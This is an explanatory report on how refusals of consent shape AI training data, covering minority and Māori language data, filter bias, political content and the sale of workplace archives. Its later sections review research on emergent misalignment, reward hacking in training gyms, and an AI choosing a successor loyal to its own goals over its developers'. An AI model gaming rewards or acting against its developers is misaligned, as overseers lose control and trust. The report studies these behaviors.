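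Developers can pay experts to fill gaps that crawling never could. They can hire doctors to write difficult cases, or lawyers to explain which part of a judgment is binding, and use this work in post-training. Companies publish too little about this work to show which specialties it covers. Some gaps are easier to fill. Official drug labels can be used without negotiation, and when Rayeed and colleagues directed questions about contraindications to these labels, accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points where the label stated the answer.

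## Whether minority perspectives are lost

A model has to learn minority perspectives mostly from what members of those groups have written. A developer can find a missing fact about a drug on its official label, but there is no official reference for how deaf people talk about hearing people or what members of a small church believe about medicine. The groups that could lose the most are speakers of smaller languages and dialects; ethnic, religious and sexual minorities; disabled people; and people with uncommon political views.

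Whether a minority's perspective is lost depends on who wrote the withheld texts as well as whom they are about. A newspaper's report on a mosque is about Muslims, but the reporter may not be Muslim. If the newspaper opts out of AI training and the mosque's website doesn't, a model will be trained on less text about the mosque, but the congregation will have written a larger share of that text.

### Two opposite predictions

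Refusals to allow AI training could remove minority perspectives from the training data. Many small groups do most of their writing on a few forums, and a forum's owner can close all of it to crawlers by editing one file. Forums and social media sites contributed to the rise in full bans that Longpre and colleagues measured. Some communities also choose to withhold their material.

Refusals could also raise minorities' share of the data, because large professional sites refuse most often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2 percent of the thousand most visited websites disallow GPTBot, compared with 13.4 percent of the top 100,000. A support group for people with a rare disability is unlikely to run a site that popular. After Fan and colleagues removed the refused text from their collection, personal blogs, where people write about their own lives, made up a somewhat larger share of what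 remained.

Suppose members of a minority wrote 50 of the 1,000 documents in a collection, including 10 of the 600 from large sites and 40 of the 400 from small ones. If the large sites withdraw half of their documents, including half of those by the minority, the minority will have written 45 of the remaining 700. Its share rises from 5 to 6.4 percent, although a model has fewer of its documents to learn from. Now suppose that 30 of the minority's 40 documents from small sites were the entire content of one forum, and that this forum withdraws them too. The minority will then have written only 15 of the remaining 670 documents, or 2.2 percent.

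When websites refuse to let their text be used for AI training, groups whose members write on many scattered sites will tend to make up a larger share of the remaining data. But a group that gathers on one site can lose most of its text through a single decision, and its members may have no say in it.

### Political leaning

The best evidence on how refusal of AI crawlers varies with a site's views is about politics. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of 3,668 news outlets, 58.0 percent of those that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as politically neutral disallow GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones.

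Websites can also be classified by the politics of their audiences. In earlier work, researchers matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links. Among about 15,200 of these sites, 18.5 percent of those with a mixed audience disallow GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0 percent of strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, mixed and partisan sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler at nearly equal rates (2.6 and 3.0 percent), so the difference is new.

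On this second measure, left and right hardly differ. The very low rate among right-leaning outlets may therefore reflect which outlets Media Bias/Fact Check puts in that category more than any trait of conservative outlets. Large conservative newspapers often block AI crawlers. In one analysis reported by Press Gazette, the Daily Mail, The Telegraph and the New York Post are among the big news sites that block all 11 crawlers studied, while Fox News and GB News allow all of them, as do The Independent and Politico.

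The mix of training data has shifted in the direction expected from these rates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that sites with strongly partisan audiences supplied 27.7 percent of tokens in FineWeb in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025. They do not claim that refusals caused the rise. Elsewhere in the paper, they report much larger increases of 54.6 percent for left-wing sites and 43.5 percent for right-wing ones between the periods before and after 2023, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

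This only loosely fits the prediction that refusals favor views outside the mainstream, because partisan views can be common. Tens of millions of Americans vote for each major party, and Fox News is one of the world's biggest news sites. A pacifist who refuses to vote has no such outlet, and neither measure would show whether her views had become rarer in the data.

More partisan text could also change how minorities appear in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that occur together unusually often in partisan writing. On strongly Republican sites, "transgender" appeared with "children", "women" and "school", and "immigrant" with "illegal" and "border". On strongly Democratic sites, "transgender" appeared with "rights" and "immigrant" with "detention". Much of this writing is probably about minorities but written by other people. A model could be trained on more text about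 transgender people than before and still learn little about what they say to one another.

### Community media, forums and small languages

Some small newsrooms also refuse AI training. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a tally by a standards body for the news industry, lists 21 of 502 publishers as using Cloudflare's Content-Signal line. Among them, CamboJA News in Cambodia, Brújula Digital in Bolivia, two newspapers in Suriname and the Democratic Voice of Burma allow search but refuse training. Their settings are identical, so they may be using Cloudflare's ready-made file without any editor having thought about it for long. The tally leaves out publishers that refuse by blocking crawlers by name, so 21 in 502 is not a refusal rate.

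No one seems to have counted how often forums or fan-writing sites refuse crawlers, broken down by the communities that use them. Counting websites would not show this, because one site can host many communities. Reddit, for example, has separate forums for people who stutter, for Sikhs and for transgender teenagers, and its decision to stop letting crawlers copy its pages freely applied to all of them.

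There is little evidence on how refusals affect different languages. When the developers of Apertus honored refusals, they lost a smaller share of their non-English text than of their English text, which suggests that smaller languages have lost less. But languages with a lot of text dominate that average, and one company's default opt-outs on Czech and Slovak sites show how quickly the rate in a single language can change. A language whose best material sits in one archive is vulnerable to a single refusal, as is a minority that writes on one forum. Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, comes close to this situation, and the guardians of one of its most important archives have deliberately refused consent.

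### Why a Māori broadcaster refuses

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and media organization that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Since the 1990s it has recorded interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. The government suppressed the language for decades. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of highly proficient speakers at about 71,000, or 1.5 percent of the country's population. According to The Spinoff, the archive holds around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers.

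Te Hiku has turned down several companies that offered to commercialize its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak ..." (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*).

Te Hiku gave its reasons in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. This guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*, carries duties to the speakers, their ancestors and their descendants, and Te Hiku wants any benefit to go back to the people the data came from. It also argues that most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, so an open release would mainly help companies that have both.

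These ideas belong to a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the movement largely concerns group rights, whereas most privacy law protects individuals. An elder who recites her family's genealogy in an interview can agree to the recording, but on this view she can't sign the genealogy away, because it belongs to her relatives too. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who describes information as a living treasure that people should look after rather than own and wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands.

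Group control doesn't solve the problem of delegated consent. A Māori teenager who wants her phone to understand her grandmother may have had no say in the refusal. Te Hiku acknowledges that communities afraid of exploitation sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own people, who then can't pass it on. It has tried to avoid this by putting its archive online for tribe members, 84 percent of whom live outside the region. It also lets outsiders use its language tools if they sign an agreement that bans surveillance, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text. The agreement binds only those who sign it, and Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy.

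The refusal did not keep Māori out of OpenAI's models. Chandran reports that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. But a company that can't use the elders' recordings has to train its models on other Māori sources, and some public ones are poor. Duncan and colleagues examined FLEURS, a widely used multilingual speech recognition test. Its Māori part consists of translated Wikipedia sentences, apparently read by four people, two of whom pronounce the language badly. The translator used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. The sentences mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

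Te Hiku built its own test from recordings of 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As its speech recognition model got better at transcribing the native speakers, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. A company that relied on FLEURS could therefore believe its model was good at Māori when the model had mainly learned a beginner's version of the language.

The community has speech recognition even though it refused outside companies. Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of speech it gathered through a public campaign. Its newer model has less than a tenth as many parameters as Whisper, and the share of words it gets wrong on Te Hiku's own test has fallen from 27 to 10 percent. Te Hiku doesn't publish the test, so outsiders can't easily check this. The outlook for chatbots is less clear, because a language model needs far more text than a speech model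 does, and little text exists in Māori.

### What filters have removed

Researchers have not measured how refusals of consent affect most of these groups. Filtering offers a comparison because it has a longer history. Developers filter out pages that contain certain words or have low quality scores, and researchers have measured whose writing is removed as a result.

C4, one of the three corpora in Longpre and colleagues' audit, leaves out pages that contain any word on a list of mostly sexual terms. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed text in African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared C4 with and without the filter. Their counts imply that it removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier labeled as African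 American English.

Fan and colleagues also removed 8 percent of their text, in their case to honor opt-outs, and average test scores barely changed. There is no sign that opt-outs have affected any dialect as much as the C4 list did, but removing 8 percent of a dataset can remove more than a third of one group's writing.

The 37 percent is only a rough figure for the dialect itself. Three native speakers checked samples of the texts the classifier had labeled and found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. Some of the genuine-looking text came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The filter list also changed which features of the dialect survived. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature in the unfiltered text but far less common in the filtered text.

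Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up at most 0.18 percent of documents in the 12 corpora they studied. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than the dialect. They also judged that more than a quarter of the African American texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce and may reinforce stereotypes. Restoring all the removed text would therefore give a model more of the dialect but might not represent its speakers fairly.

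Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended these findings to other groups in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested filters that developers use before pretraining, as well as guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The table shows how often five of these systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and sentences mentioning cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

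| System | Used | Flagged, cisgender | Flagged, transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | Before training | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| List of slurs | Before training | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | In the chatbot | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | In the chatbot | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | In the chatbot | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high partly because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not measure how much of all writing about transgender people the filters remove. Four of the five systems were more likely to flag sentences that mention transgender people. The list of slurs was less likely to flag them, because it contains no vocabulary associated with transgender people. How much text about a group is lost depends heavily on which filter the developer chooses. The list of sexual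 terms flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mention Central Americans, while the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1 percent of the same sentences.

Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged, including a review that praised a story's lesbian and drag queen characters. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the students might have agreed with the filters more often on typical text.

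Quality filters also cause losses, so removing fewer offensive words would not fix everything. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, compares scores from the Dolma corpus's filters with the predictions of a small model trained on that corpus. The model was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is a correlation, and odd sentences may be hard to predict regardless of filtering. Still, a quality filter could remove a community's everyday speech even if nobody intended to censor it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that quality filters leave most toxic text in place and affect mentions of men most, so the groups that lose out are not always the ones a critic would expect.

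A developer who notices that a filter has removed text in a dialect can change the filter and recover the text. If the speakers or the owner of their website has refused consent, the developer needs their permission, which may be hard to get from thousands of people who have no agreed representative.

### From the data to the answers

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on whether the mix of training data affects a chatbot's opinions. It compares the political content of training data with the opinions that models express, using three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data overlap very little.

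Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to label the documents' positions on eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state. They then gave the trained models 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Because a model's answer can change with the phrasing, they tested each statement with 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and collected 30 answers for each combination.

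Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with a ratio of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining data. The models also mostly favored left-leaning policies. Across the eight areas, the average correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data was 0.88. Ceron and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found a strong correlation between training data and models' views on issues before the US Supreme Court.

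The study can't show that models would move right if refusals removed some left-leaning text, as its researchers acknowledge. Each correlation rests on only eight policy areas. The pretraining datasets were also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably have matched another model's data almost as well as its own. The researchers didn't test whether changing the data changed a model's opinions. Even if the link is causal, refusals may shift the mix of views in the data by only a few points, and a model could easily give the same answer at 60 percent support as at 63 percent.

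The study also helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, but only for OLMo 3, the only model family with open data from both stages. The model leaned the same way before post-training as after it. The post-training data contained less political text, 2.46 percent of documents compared with 5.4 percent in pretraining, but that text was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the example answers and 4.46 to 1 in the data on preferred answers. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction of the model's opinions, and post-training data could have made them firmer.

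When post-training makes a model's opinions more consistent, minority opinions appear less often in its answers. Ceron and colleagues scored answers from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement. If a model agrees with free childcare in 65 of 100 answers before post-training and in 95 afterward, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the opposing answers fall from 35 to 5. This can happen without any text being removed from the training data, and the model may still be able to explain the opposing view if asked. Some of the gain in consistency is harmless, since before post-training, models follow instructions badly and often waver for that reason.

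For views that many people have written about, post-training is therefore more likely than missing text to make the answers users get more uniform. Ceron and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's political leaning in one language also changed its answers in others, so a company's choices about English post-training examples could affect a user who writes in Slovak.

Guardrails can further narrow the range of answers users see. If a chatbot accurately describes a transgender woman's life and a guardrail such as Llama Guard flags the description, the user may never see it, regardless of what the model learned in training. Stranisci and colleagues tested guardrails on isolated sentences, so the guardrails' error rates could be lower in full conversations. A company can correct such errors by adjusting or replacing the guardrail, without collecting new text.

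Missing text matters more where few sources exist. A developer can use post-training to make a chatbot mention the Māori view of data ownership more often, because Māori scholars have published it in English. The developer can't use post-training to teach a model how people in the far north spoke in the 1930s if the only good recordings belong to an archive that has refused to let them be used for training.

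## How models learn professional norms without workplace records

The elders' recordings in Te Hiku's archive are an extreme case of knowledge that exists in only one place. Much of what people know about behaving well at work is also hard to find in public, because they express it in messages, notes and drafts. Passwords and no-training terms keep most of these out of training data, so developers have turned to substitutes, from the archives of bankrupt companies to fictional offices.

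### Stated norms and practiced norms

A stated norm is a standard of conduct that a profession has written down, for instance in a code of ethics, a textbook or a disciplinary ruling. A practiced norm is the way competent members apply those standards, such as how an auditor words a refusal to sign. Stated norms are largely public, but the evidence of practiced norms is mostly in private records.

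Suppose a nurse on a night shift notices that a doctor has ordered ten times the dose a patient had the night before. From published text, a model can learn nearly everything an exam would ask about this. A nursing code requires her to put the patient's safety first and question an order that looks unsafe. A textbook gives the steps: check the drug's label, ask the doctor, go to someone senior if the answer doesn't resolve the concern, and write down what happened. A ruling against a nurse who gave such a dose might hold that following orders is no defense.

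The hospital's messaging system would also show how the nurse questions the order. She writes that the order is for 10 milligrams and the patient had 1 milligram last night, and asks the doctor to confirm before she gives it. He replies that it's fine. She answers that she is holding the dose and calling the pharmacist. A model trained on many such exchanges could learn that the nurse first gives both numbers and asks a question, so the doctor can correct a slip without embarrassment, and that in her second message she neither accuses him nor asks permission. It could also learn how long nurses wait between the two messages.

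The same system would also contain records of nurses who gave the dose because the doctor sounded annoyed. Records show what people do, which often falls short of their profession's standards, so a developer would still need the stated norm to tell good examples from bad ones. The records would also be incomplete, since many nurses would call the doctor instead of writing.

Some accounts of professional practice are public. Nurses write memoirs and argue on forums, and inquiries into hospital deaths quote staff messages. But inquiries mostly examine cases that ended badly, so a model that relied on them would have few examples of doubts that a colleague resolved in five minutes.

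### Archives of closed companies

In April 2026, Forbes reported that startups were selling their internal records to AI developers as they shut down. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* reproduces its account of cielo24, a transcription company that sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails, project tickets and files for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, which helps companies wind down, brokered the sale. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that SimpleClosure had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, with payouts of $10,000 to $100,000 per company, although cielo24 evidently got more. By October the number of deals had passed 150, and 47 percent of SimpleClosure's deals included a sale of code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

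These archives let a buyer follow one problem through several systems. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of a ticket about an employee who can't log in. The engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and the code repository shows what they changed. Textbooks seldom show all of this for a single fault.

The employees who wrote the messages usually have no say in the sale. The Forbes account of cielo24's closure mentions consent from investors but none from employees, and IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that such sales often happen without workers' knowledge. SimpleClosure says it removes personally identifiable information. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that legislators in Washington state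 are promoting a bill that would prohibit the sale of even de-identified workplace records. The bill's sponsor says current state law lets employers treat workers' messages like "scrap metal".

The archives on sale come from an unusual set of workplaces. A 12-person software startup has no hospital wards or courtrooms, and perhaps nobody whose job is to receive complaints. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that in Europe a defunct company can't sell data it never had a right to, so American firms may supply more than their share. Successful companies also have more reason to refuse, because they can lose customers by selling company emails. In one case, Warmly, a startup that the software company HubSpot was about to acquire, turned down offers of up to $300,000 from data companies that included Mercor.

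Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether a failed company's practices are the best preparation for succeeding in business. The concern is reasonable, because a young firm short of money may skip reviews, promise customers too much and praise whoever ships fastest. But many startups fail because too few people want the product, and they may still have kept careful accounts. A failing company's archive may even contain more examples of people delivering bad news honestly than a successful company's. No one appears to have tested whether models pick up unusual habits from failed companies' archives. According to MIT Technology Review, no company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

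Sales may spread beyond failed startups. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million for companies' internal files. In the largest known purchase, Google won the data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt but long-established company, with a $10 million bid in August 2026. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026) reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a later court filing that raises the number of emails to about 1.9 billion.

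An airline has regulated procedures, unions and staff whose errors can kill people, so its records should contain far more professional conduct like the nurse's than a startup's do. But the flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and Google agreed to exclude health data, drug and alcohol tests, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor will review the de-identified data. These protections for employees are sensible, but they also remove the files most likely to show a mechanic reporting a mistake or a manager dealing with one. The archive will probably be a better guide to scheduling than to admitting mistakes, although the emails may still discuss such cases.

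### Contractors, paid experts and simulated offices

Developers can also buy real work from the people who did it. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the training data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from current or past jobs. Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* says that contractors supply the original request and the file that answered it for each task, and that the purpose is to evaluate AI agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also wants the files for training. Contractors must remove confidential details with a tool OpenAI provides, and legal experts quoted by Storyboard18 consider it risky to rely on contractors' judgment.

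This method favors finished products. An auditor's final report would qualify, but the argument with the client that delayed it for a week probably would not. The method may also collect the least from contractors who are strictest about confidentiality. A lawyer who believes she must never show a client's file to outsiders won't upload even a redacted one.

Paid experts can avoid the problem by inventing cases. A nurse might write up the doubtful dose and add a grading guide: 3 points for holding the dose, 3 for contacting the doctor, 2 for stating both doses and 2 for recording the exchange. A second model then scores the trained model's answers against the guide, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer that calls the doctor incompetent could still get all 10 points, because the guide doesn't cover tone. Grading guides include only what experts think of and can put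 into words, so they are closer to stated norms than to practice.

Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov et al., 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists rated answers to mental health requests and agreed so little that that study's researchers would not call the ratings usable. A developer who hires one expert per case would not see such disagreement, and the model would learn that expert's preferences.

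An AI agent in a simulated workplace, often called a reinforcement learning gym, practices whole tasks and gets a reward when it completes them. The company micro1 sells access to "Roots", an invented holding company where agents handle financial services and complicated calendars. Surge AI, another data company, buys real archives to build its gyms. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, cares more about varied, detailed conversations than about volume. By that standard, one firm's Slack messages may be worth more than all of another firm's messages, emails and calendars.

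Even when a gym uses real messages as its setting, the agent doesn't necessarily learn to behave like the people who wrote them, because the reward determines which conduct it learns. If the reward depends only on how many tasks the agent finishes in an hour, an agent that stops to ask a supervisor about a doubtful invoice will score lower than one that pays it. OpenAI's sycophantic update showed how a badly weighted reward can change a model's manner. A gym's designer could reward asking, but would first have to decide when a doubt is serious enough, and the missing records would have contained examples of that judgment.

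### Bad advice that spreads

Several experiments show that training a model on a small amount of data can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the experiment to ordinary advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on the wrong answers from any one field made the model misbehave broadly, and more than training on the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones.

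The effect depends heavily on the rest of the training data. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two smaller models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. One of the six models, trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time, but the other five showed almost no broad misalignment. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data hid the misbehavior from general tests, while the models still misbehaved on questions that resembled the bad training data.

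Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, which vary with the kind of data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to make harmful recommendations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces the effect to individual training examples and finds that some contribute much more than others.

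For a developer who buys workplace archives, these results mainly point to a risk in what the archives contain. Experienced people give subtly wrong advice every day, and a filter will miss more of it than of obviously wrong advice. Errors were far more concentrated in the experiments than they would be in any company's email, so the risk from an ordinary archive is probably small. Gyms carry a related risk. *Knowingly Wrong* lists studies in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks for reward, including during the training of production models.

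### Why lacking good examples is different

Training on a document makes a model more likely to produce text like it. Training on 6,000 wrong medical answers therefore makes a model more likely to give wrong answers, but if a hospital withholds 6,000 messages, the model relies on whatever its other data suggests about how nurses behave. The resulting behavior may be poor, but the hospital's refusal doesn't make it worse. Emergent misalignment is thus not evidence that a model deprived of good professional examples will also become misaligned.

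*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the difference, although its subject is the conduct of AI systems. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, which took out about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI acted badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

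The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would carry over.

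| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations with synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples made the model slightly worse, and only in the situations they described. Removing most of the discussion of AI made it better, presumably because much of that discussion is alarming. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the other questions.

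Most of the benefit survived post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct conduct the model has seen often. The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. Without the instruction, the model that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for one that saw them only in the last 1 percent of its training.

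If professional conduct works the same way, a model trained without workplace records would miss out on an improvement but would not learn bad habits. The improvement also might not require real records, since other models wrote all the good examples in this experiment. Many of these examples show an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it chose the good one, so they are more like the nurse's messages than like a line in her code of ethics.

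The analogy has limits. The writer of a synthetic document knows that an AI should not deceive its developers, but a model writing an exchange between a nurse and a doctor may not have learned how good nurses phrase such things. If it hasn't, models trained on the exchange will learn its guess. Tice and colleagues also tested only small models, on questions with two options, and trained each model once. Scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, so a developer who adds examples of good conduct still has to keep bad advice out of the training data.

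### Tests of professional conduct

Most tests of AI at work measure whether a model can do a task, but a few newer ones measure whether it will do a task that its user's profession forbids. The most detailed of these is TenetBench, which Anichkov and colleagues built from 15 Russian codes of professional ethics. For each clause they tested, they generated requests that conflict with it and paired each one with a legitimate request in the same setting. If a code requires advisers to give clients an itemized statement, for example, the conflicting request might ask for a statement that combines the items. Specialists rated nearly all the conflicting requests as plausible for the profession.

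They tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode on 279 of these pairs. In 67 percent of the answers to conflicting requests, the model wrote text that breached the clause, usually without a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best result, keeping to the clause on 85 percent of the tasks, while the weakest model did so on 12 percent. None of the careful models refused more than 8 of the 279 legitimate requests, so they were not just refusing everything. The judging model also found a breach in 17 percent of the answers to legitimate requests, and human specialists flagged such answers about as often, so some of the conflict may come from the settings themselves.

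| Subject of the clause | Kept to the clause, all 14 | Top three | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 61% | 90% | 53% |
| Misleading communication | 37% | 79% | 25% |
| Professional competence | 30% | 77% | 17% |
| Conflicts of interest | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| Required procedures | 23% | 67% | 11% |

Models do best on confidentiality, probably because general safety training already teaches them to protect private information. They do worst on duties specific to a profession. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that professional and general ethics are separate, and these results fit that view. A model can be polite, honest and harmless and still fail to explain why a procurement officer must disclose that the winning bidder is her cousin.

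Missing workplace records are a poor explanation for most of this gap, because the codes are public. A model might never have learned an obscure Russian code, and including the text with the request would show whether that is the problem. But the models often noticed that something was wrong, and 400 of the 551 answers that contained a warning but no refusal still breached the clause. When the researchers turned on reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks on which it kept to the clause fell from 71 to 53 percent. Both runs used the same trained model, so differences in training data can't explain the drop. In these cases the models seem to have lacked a firm enough tendency to decline, which post-training with public codes could strengthen.

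Workplace records might help more with obligations, which the eleven lower-ranked models met only 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for prohibitions. A text can breach an obligation just by leaving something out, and a shortened report looks like ordinary editing to anyone who doesn't know what such reports normally contain. A model that had read thousands of complete reports might notice the omission. However, published templates could teach much of the same thing, and the top three models did about equally well on prohibitions and obligations.

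Other tests also suggest that developers can't assume a model's conduct will improve with its knowledge of a field. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested models against the American codes for lawyers and doctors and the CFA Institute's standards for investment professionals. Models specialized in a field were not reliably more ethical than general ones, and some failed more often. Workplace records might still help, because the specialized models may have learned mostly facts and terminology.

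None of these tests could detect the loss of norms that professionals follow in practice, because the tests start from published rules. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which covers Australian mental health ethics, uses public guidelines and official sample materials but no clinical records or therapy transcripts. Anichkov and colleagues estimate that a written answer alone can breach only about one in five clauses of a professional code. The other clauses concern what people do, such as whether the nurse calls the pharmacist after the doctor says the dose is fine. A model could score perfectly on TenetBench and still raise a concern too late, too rudely or with the wrong person.

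Researchers who want to test whether a model has learned professional norms need examples of good practice to compare it with, and those examples are in the same private records that developers can't get. But testing requires less permission than training. A hospital could remove the nurses' replies from a few hundred old exchanges, have a model write its own, and ask senior nurses to judge both without knowing which is which. The messages would not have to leave the hospital or enter any model's training data.

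## Choosing data for alignment when permission is scarce

Suppose a developer runs the blind test on the hospital's old exchanges, and the senior nurses prefer their colleagues' messages to the model's. If the developer isn't allowed to train on the hospital's records, it could improve the model by giving more weight to the nursing text it already has, buying more, paying nurses to write examples, having another model write them, or letting the hospital train part of the model. A developer whose model serves speakers of a small language badly has the same options. Which one will help depends on whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't use it.

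### Giving more weight to what remains

Reweighting makes each remaining document also stand in for similar documents that are missing. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the standard weight. Let s be 1 for a document that stayed in the data, and let x describe what kind of document it is:

```
w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)
```

The weight is the overall chance of staying divided by the chance for documents of that kind.

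Suppose a collection about patient care has 900 documents by doctors and 100 by nurses, and refusals leave 720 of the doctors' and 10 of the nurses'. The overall chance of staying is 0.73. Each doctor's document gets a weight of 0.73/0.80, or 0.91, and each nurse's document gets 0.73/0.10, or 7.3. The nurses' ten documents then count as 73 out of 730, which restores their original share of 10 percent.

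If only one nurse's document had stayed, its weight would be about 72, and the model would learn that writer's habits as if they were typical of nurses. With no nurses' documents left, the formula would divide by zero. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on the same problem in drug discovery, concludes that recovering what is entirely missing requires assumptions or evidence from outside the selected data.

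The remaining documents must also resemble the missing ones. If all ten come from a hospital's recruitment blog, reweighting gives the model 7.3 times as much recruitment text. When the remaining documents are typical, reweighting can work well. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) reports that reweighting a biased sample can produce a model close to one trained on the full data.

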